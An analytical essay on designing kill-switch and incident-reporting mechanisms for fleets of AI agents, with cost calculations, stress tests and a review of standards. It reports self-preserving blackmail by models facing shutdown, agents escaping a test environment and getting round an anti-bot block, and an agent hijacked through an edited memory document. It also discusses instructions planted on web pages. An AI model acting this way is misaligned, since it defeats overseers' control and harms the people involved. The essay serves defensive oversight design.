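Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI systems have the skills to make false complaints, though it doesn't show how often people use them to do so. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional company emails, worked out that a supervisor who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Perez reports that leading models from several companies blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs in the same series of tests. The researchers had built an extreme situation, but an extortionist making a false complaint also needs to find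 a damaging fact and write a message that pressures the right person.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested in early 2026 were less capable of running a campaign alone, since they needed a lot of human help to set up email accounts and usually asked for detailed instructions. When a test meant to keep out bots blocked one agent from downloading a research paper, another agent suggested a different address for the same paper, which worked. A similar test on a complaint form would slow down machine-written complaints, but would not stop them if another form lacked one. By July, the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment were coordinating through their own message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

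Agents may also report one another, which could be useful because they can read logs faster than people and without tiring. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent warned that a researcher was manipulating another agent, and the two agents agreed on a safety policy. OpenAI's AI monitor already does a similar job. But several copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement should count for little more than a single report.

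An outsider can also take control of an agent that others trust. One researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" for its Discord server with him and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" with instructions for how Ash should behave. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server, sent unauthorised emails, and shared the document with other agents. If Ash had sent a formal complaint, the operator could have verified the sender and found an agent with an honest owner and no history of abuse. To trace the complaint to the researcher, the operator would have needed a record of what Ash had read.

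## A worked design for an AI stop that many parties can pull

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents that order supplies for restaurants, clinics and other small businesses. Users, the company's staff, outside researchers, other agents and a regulator may each raise an alarm. All figures for this fleet are illustrative. The agents work around the clock, or 720,000 agent-hours in a 30-day month, and each agent-hour is worth $5. The company receives 20 false reports that month.

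### Stopping the fleet or pausing one agent

The company could let any report stop the whole fleet for 24 hours. Each false report would waste 24,000 agent-hours. If no two stops overlapped, the company would lose 480,000 agent-hours to the 20 reports, or two-thirds of the month's total. If the reports arrived at random times, some stops would overlap and the loss would be about 350,000 agent-hours.

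Alternatively, a report could pause only the agent it concerns, for at most two hours, while a person decides whether to stop anything more. The same 20 reports would then pause agents for at most 40 agent-hours in total, and the company would lose at most $200 instead of up to $2.4 million. There would probably be fewer false reports too, because a competitor could do only $10 of damage with one report, compared with $120,000 under the fleet stop.

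The single-agent pause is worse when the whole fleet is faulty. Suppose a bad software update makes every agent order ten times the right quantity. A fleet stop ends the damage at the first report. A single-agent pause leaves the other 999 agents running until the reviewer acts, which may take two hours. The fleet stop is the better choice if

H > (cost of false fleet stops − cost of false single-agent pauses) ÷ (1,000 agents × 2 hours × p)

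where H is the harm that each faulty agent does per hour and p is the number of fleet-wide faults per month. With one such fault every month, H has to exceed about $1,200. With one a year, it has to exceed $14,400, because twelve months of false stops then count against a single fault.

However, a 24-hour stop is easy to improve on. The company could stop the whole fleet for two hours after any report and use that time to investigate.

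| Response to any report | Agent-hours lost to 20 false reports | Beats the single-agent pause if H exceeds, with one fault a month | With one fault a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, 24 hours | 480,000 | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| Whole fleet, 2 hours | 40,000 | $100 | $1,200 |
| One agent, 2 hours | 40 | – | – |

An agent that orders napkins for a café will seldom waste $1,200 an hour, but one that orders medicines for a clinic could do more harm than that with one wrong dose. A company with many clinics among its customers might therefore reasonably prefer the two-hour fleet stop. Either two-hour design needs a reviewer on duty at all times, which costs $21,600 a month at $30 an hour. That is far more than false single-agent pauses cost ($200), but much less than two-hour fleet stops would cost ($200,000).

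The company can also reduce the harm done while the reviewer decides. If the reviewer must answer within 15 minutes, H has to be eight times as high before a fleet stop is better. Perez proposes a legal requirement to delay the irreversible effect of certain actions so that a person can intervene. If every order waited two hours before going to the supplier, and the reviewer stopped the fleet within two hours of the report, staff could cancel all the orders placed since the report. Customers would get slower deliveries, and a clinic that has run out of a drug would need an exception.

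The company might instead reverse bad orders after they have gone out. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call such mechanisms rollbacks and note that merchants find it harder to predict demand if customers can undo orders, and that developers have less reason to prevent mistakes. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone.

### Separating the alarm from the decision

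After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds. According to Perez, only the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. The ordering fleet can follow the same principle, with wider stops requiring stronger evidence.

| Stop | Who can start it | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Anyone | A report | 2 hours |
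| Agents that share a supplier or software version | One reviewer | The fault appears in the reported agent's records or in a test | 6 hours |
| Whole fleet | One reviewer | The fault appears in a random sample of agents | 2 hours, once per reviewer |
| Whole fleet, extended | Two other reviewers | The fault is still present | 24 hours at a time |

Reporters whose identity the company has not checked also face limits as a group. They can pause any one agent only once a week, and they can have no more than 20 agents paused at a time. Reports beyond these limits still go to the reviewer but don't pause anything.

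The pause has to work without the agent's cooperation. TechTarget, a trade publisher, advises companies in its guide to AI kill switches to keep the switch outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. Perez points out that an agent cut off from one tool may retry or find another route. The company should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to order anything from any supplier. It should also check who sent the pause command before carrying it out.

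**Evidence.** An outsider can plant text in an agent's inbox, so the company should store its own order records where neither outsiders nor the agents can change them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need to know about an attack on an agent, including what the agent read, what it changed in its memory, which tools it used and on whose behalf it acted. Some of this information may exist only while the agent is working, so the company must save it then.

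Investigators also need to know whether a person approved the action. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error. A reader could have reported that agent in good faith, and records of who did what would let a reviewer clear it.

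A test that the reviewer can repeat is even better than a record. If a reporter says that an agent multiplies every flour order by ten, the reviewer can ask a spare copy of the agent to order flour. A false report cannot make a healthy copy fail, as long as the reviewer keeps the reporter's text out of the test. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that 199 of its 244 verified incidents qualified for an attempt at reproduction, because the agent had chosen the harmful action and repeating it would not require training a model. Some of those attempts might fail, but the count suggests that reviewers could often try.

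**Reports and reporters.** Independent reports from people with good records should move a case up the reviewer's queue, but they should not stop the fleet automatically, since an attacker can build a good record on easy cases. Chan and colleagues suggest tying an agent's actions to a person or company, whose name need not be public. The ordering company could then count a hundred alarms from one customer's agents as one report.

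**Expiry.** Lido, a cryptocurrency service that earns a return on customers' deposits, uses limited pauses because a full vote of its governing organisation can take days. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a version that let three of six trusted signers pause withdrawals once, for 11 days. If unused, the power expired on 1 March 2026. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a newer version with no expiry date, but a committee that pauses a component can't pause it again until a full vote restores that power.

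Lido also makes a long pause harder to obtain than a short one. *LIP-28*, a Lido governance proposal, requires more of the same signers to agree before they can prolong a pause under certain conditions. Any one member of a six-member committee can halt new deposits, while making a deposit takes four signatures, according to Lido's *Deposit Security Module*. The ordering fleet similarly lets one reviewer start a fleet stop but requires two others to extend it.

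Lido's experience provides little evidence about abuse, because only a few chosen signers can start these pauses. The forum proposal *CircuitBreaker* reports that nobody triggered the older mechanism in three years. It also describes the work of replacing the mechanism each year when it expired. The designers made this inconvenient on purpose, to push the organisation towards a permanent solution.

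Automatic expiry suits a stop based on suspicion, but it would be dangerous once the company has confirmed a fault. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. As Perez recounts, the order set no date for the aircraft's return, and each plane could fly again only after specified corrections. The company should likewise keep a faulty fleet off until the repaired agents pass the test that exposed the fault. The reviewers would still have to renew the stop every day, so that nobody could forget it.

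One named reviewer on duty should be responsible for each report and decide within two hours. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the paused agent resumes and the report goes to a colleague. If a late review triggered a wider stop instead, an attacker could stop the fleet by keeping the reviewer busy. The company can make an exception when an automatic test has already reproduced the fault. In that case, a missed deadline should stop the fleet for two hours.

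**Protection for reporters.** Reporters who make honest mistakes should not lose money or the right to report again. Someone who invents evidence, or keeps sending baseless reports after a warning, should lose the power to pause agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, avoid punishing reporters, and remove identifying details. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against safety employees who report certain catastrophic risks. Outside researchers are not employees, so the company should promise in writing not to sue those who test its agents responsibly.

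**A public log.** For each stop, the company should publish the scope, the length, the type of reporter, the outcome and a number in place of the reviewer's name. Customers could then see whether one reviewer rejected far more alarms than the others. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose secrets in its report. They recommend broad categories instead of narrative, with enough cases in each that nobody can identify a reporter. With about 20 reports a month, the company would have to combine several months of reports before publishing some of the details.

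### Trying to break the design

The table compares the 24-hour fleet stop with the refined design.

| Test | Loss with the fleet stop | Loss with the refined design |
|---|---|---|
| One liar, one report | 24,000 agent-hours | 2 agent-hours |
| 200 coordinated reports | Up to the whole month | 40 to 400 agent-hours |
| Planted instruction on a supplier's page | 24,000 agent-hours or more | 2 agent-hours if the reviewer traces it, about 2,000 if the reviewer first stops the fleet |
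| Extortionist against one customer | 24,000 agent-hours per report | At most 10 agent-hours a month |
| Captured reviewer makes a false stop | 24,000 agent-hours | About 2,000 agent-hours, once |
| Unknown person reports a real emergency | Almost no delay | Up to 2 more hours of the fault |

Someone who lies to trigger the stop gets one agent paused for two hours. The reviewer then finds nothing wrong in the records, and the liar's account loses the power to pause agents.

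Two hundred coordinated accounts could each name a different agent. If they all report at once, the cap lets them pause only 20 agents, for a total of 40 agent-hours. If they spread their reports over the month, they can pause 200 agents for two hours each. Even with unlimited false accounts, attackers could pause each agent at most five times in 30 days under the refined design, for a total of 10,000 agent-hours, or 1.4% of the fleet's hours that month. Under the fleet stop, 30 reports at 24-hour intervals would keep every agent off all month.

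The planted instruction is harder to handle. Suppose a saboteur hides text on a supplier's page that makes agents order 500 boxes instead of five. An agent that follows it has placed a bad order, so the first pause is correct. If the reviewer can trace the instruction to its source in the records, they can block that page for all agents and leave the fleet running. A reviewer who finds the same fault in many agents and doesn't yet know the cause would be right to stop the fleet. The saboteur would then disrupt the fleet for up to two hours, or longer if two other reviewers could not find the cause either.

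An extortionist might threaten a florist with repeated pauses. The florist can lose at most ten hours of the agent's work a month to unverified accounts, which is worth $50 on average. The extortionist also has nothing to offer in return for payment, because the pause ends by itself and the reviewer decides the case whether or not he withdraws the report. A pause could still hurt the florist on the day before Valentine's Day. The company could reduce that harm by letting customers order by hand while their agent is paused.

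A captured reviewer, one who has taken a bribe or obeys somebody outside the company, can stop the fleet for two hours but then loses that power until colleagues restore it. Such a reviewer would do more damage by rejecting true alarms. If one of five reviewers is captured and the company assigns reports at random, a true alarm has a 20% chance of reaching that person. The reporter could appeal to another reviewer, but a fleet-wide fault might run for two more hours. The company also has to call in the appeal reviewer from outside the shift, or the captured one could wait until nobody else was on duty.

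The unknown person with a real emergency might be a delivery driver who notices that several restaurants have ordered ten times their usual amount of flour. The driver has no record with the company and names one restaurant, whose agent pauses at once. The reviewer reproduces the fault on a spare copy, finds it in ten other agents and stops the fleet, perhaps within 20 minutes. If the reviewer takes the full two hours and each faulty agent wastes $200 an hour, the delay costs about $400,000. The two-hour wait on outgoing orders would prevent most of that loss.

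### What still fails

A flood of false reports can delay a true one. If the reviewer needs 15 minutes for each of 200 reports, the driver's report could wait 50 hours. Running the tests automatically would help. Grouping reports of the same fault would also help, but an attacker can invent 200 different faults. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use incident reports to distract regulators from real incidents. A saboteur who wants one faulty agent left running can also use up its weekly pause with a false report, so that the next unknown person's report doesn't pause it. The company could reserve some pauses for verified reporters, but this would not help the driver.

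Some faults don't appear in a small sample. If a fault affects 5% of the agents, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen agents all look healthy. The reviewer would have to check about 60 to bring that chance below 5%. Other faults leave orders looking normal. For example, an agent might reveal one customer's prices to another in ordinary emails, and the order records and the two-hour wait would do little against that.

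The company must also decide what happens if the agents lose contact with the control system that can stop them. TechTarget recommends that agents switch to a locked or limited mode, which prevents them from running unsupervised. But anyone who can cut the connection can then stop the fleet without making a report. Letting the agents finish orders that a person has already approved would limit the damage.

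Finally, the company's rules cannot bind a government. The regulator can use the ordinary reporting channel, but a legal order to shut down the fleet, like the export-control order to Anthropic, would override every limit in the design. Perez proposes that emergency orders to companies that control AI infrastructure identify the activity to stop, state their reasons, expire unless the authority renews them on fresh evidence, and say who may certify that the system can resume. A legislature would have to impose such limits.

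### Published proposals and standards

Chan and colleagues propose an incident reporting system with three parts: tools for people and agents to file reports, a way for operators to filter out spurious ones, and a way for operators to analyse and answer large numbers of them. Agents matter as reporters because a company often cannot see what its agent does to somebody else's agent. The paper leaves open whether reporters should have to prove they are real people, and how people might abuse rollbacks. It sets out research directions, so it does not give the thresholds, time limits and quotas that the fleet needs.

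Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no standard yet existed for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Their preliminary list of what to report mainly covers the agent and what it did. A company trying to learn from false alarms would probably also need to record the reporter's history, the length of the pause and the final decision. The paper also discusses two international standards that deal more with control than with complaints. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers making AI systems controllable from outside, and ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight of AI systems in operation.

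In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the center asked for comments by 9 March on subjects including monitoring, logging, incident response and human supervision, but a request for comments does not give a company a procedure for handling 200 incoming reports.

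Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but agents that order kitchen supplies probably don't count as high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty also depends on harm, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that has not yet hurt anyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that providers of AI systems must investigate an incident but have no specific duty to report the result, and that the Act explicitly tells authorities to respond only when a serious incident involves a high-risk system.

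Perez would give businesses that use AI systems more influence over that response. If they provided credible evidence that a system may need to be stopped, the regulator would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period, just as the fleet's reviewer must meet a deadline. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system or service, and none settles who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence.
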